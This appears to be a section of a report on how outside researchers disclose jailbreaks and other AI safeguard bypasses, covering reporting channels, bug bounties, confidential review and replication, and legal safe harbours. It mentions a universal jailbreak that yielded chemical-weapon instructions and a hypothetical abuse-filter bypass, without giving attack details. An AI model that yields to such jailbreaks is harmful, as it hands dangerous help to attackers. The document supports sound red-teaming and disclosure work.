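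Many outside researchers have nowhere to send a report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined the policies of 264 companies and found that 36% provided no reporting channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the AI Frontiers article on disclosure, emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

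Google doubts that disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". AI Frontiers disputes this, saying that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after training on a few examples. How long a researcher should wait before publishing depends on which view is right. A deadline of a few months is reasonable if developers can fix most jailbreaks, but if they can't, the deadline may pass before the weakness is fixed.

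Reporting to several developers is a separate problem. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems. Only three accept anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. Developers said they need to know a model's exact version and how the user accessed it, but most of the forms record only the model's name.

Longpre and colleagues built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, that prepares one report for many recipients. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in forms for a dozen organisations could otherwise take a day or more. When the tool was released in July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes plans to connect it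 to the CERT Coordination Center, which could then notify everyone affected.

### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws. It gives them a legal way to sell a bypass, but the developer usually sets the terms. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which covers jailbreaks of its safety classifiers, requires an application and sets payments by an internal rubric. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for chemical, biological and nuclear risks require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's non-disclosure terms cover even flaws it has already fixed. Participants may be unable to warn other developers whose models have the same weakness.

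According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has more open terms. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, report it to other developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, but the programme pays nothing. For paid programmes, AI Frontiers proposes an agreement that keeps full prompts and harmful answers confidential but lets researchers describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed.

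The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI welcomed such bounties in September 2025 but warned that running one doesn't automatically make a model safer. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they advised developers to define the scope clearly, address known weaknesses before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They left open how public a programme should be and how to handle attacks that transfer.

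### Vetted access and outside replication

A researcher can also give the attack to a few trusted people who check it and publish only their verdict. For the invented abuse filter, an outside tester could submit the 50 withheld messages to version 2.3. If all 50 get past the filter, the reported successes are real. The tester could then run the search on 50 new messages to see whether it works beyond those in the original test. If it succeeded on 11 of them (22%), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 36%, which is consistent with the original 25%.

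Academic conferences already provide for part of this. The 2027 rules of the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading security conference, require every submission to explain how readers can get its code and data, or why they can't (USENIX, *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers*, 2026). Researchers may withhold material from the public because of "adversarial risk", but the organisers ask them to show it to the reviewers in confidence if at all possible. Researchers can also ask to delay publication until the conference opens in August 2027, about seven months after the first group's final papers are due.

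Confidential review is weaker than replication because reviewers may read the code without running it, and the separate check that the code reproduces the results is optional. Under the previous year's rules, USENIX let researchers withhold material such as exploits for unpatched flaws but still expected them to share the rest.

USENIX's ethics rules, by contrast, have loosened. For 2026, USENIX required an appendix analysing how the work affects everyone with a stake in it. The 2027 rules strongly encourage an ethics appendix but no longer require one, although reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. ACM CCS, another large security conference, followed the USENIX policy for 2026 and told researchers that approval from their institution's ethics board is not always enough.

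The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a similar division for deployed safeguards. Developers first state what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they are considering and what they assume. They then describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular retests, and argue that all this is sufficient. Outside organisations should either produce the evidence or assess it, and the public may get a redacted version. The guidance is voluntary, so a developer can choose both the assessor and the redactions.

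AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, said in 2024 that it keeps its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and publishes only some of its results. A developer that knew the exact tests could train its filter to pass them. But this secrecy means outsiders have to trust both the tests and the selection of results.

### Legal protection for researchers

These arrangements depend on outsiders being willing to test. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* points out that leading companies' terms of service prohibit much independent safety research, so a researcher who tests a filter risks a ban or a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits by the company, and a technical one would protect them from losing their accounts. The company should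 not be the sole judge of who acted in good faith.

In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, published a standard legal promise of this kind, as SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reports. A company that adopts it authorises good-faith AI research and agrees not to take legal action over that research. But HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* states that adopting the promise doesn't change which systems a programme covers, and the promise binds only the company that makes it.

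US law offers researchers partial protection. CyberScoop reports that the Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring criminal charges under the main federal anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* adds that the Copyright Office acknowledged a gap in protection for AI research but granted no exemption. Research on trustworthiness that has no security purpose is especially exposed to legal risk.

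Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026), in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, report that US and UK anti-hacking laws lead some researchers to abandon projects, keep flaws they have found to themselves, or leave the field.

### What outsiders lose without reproduction

When outsiders can't reproduce a result, errors in the search or the judging are more likely to go unnoticed. A reader of the sample report could see that the automatic judge was wrong about 12 of the 62 attempts it marked as successes, but would have to trust the raters' verdicts on the other 50.

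Outsiders also can't test a claim that an attack has been fixed, such as Anthropic's figure of over 99% for Fable 5. An independent tester with the search program could check whether new versions of the attack still get through.

Later researchers also lose a point of comparison. *Claudini* could credit a higher success rate to better search algorithms only because the guard model had not changed. But the operator of a hosted filter may replace it at any time. Unless someone keeps the old filter and the old search, nobody can tell whether a lower success rate next year means the filter has improved or the new search is weaker.
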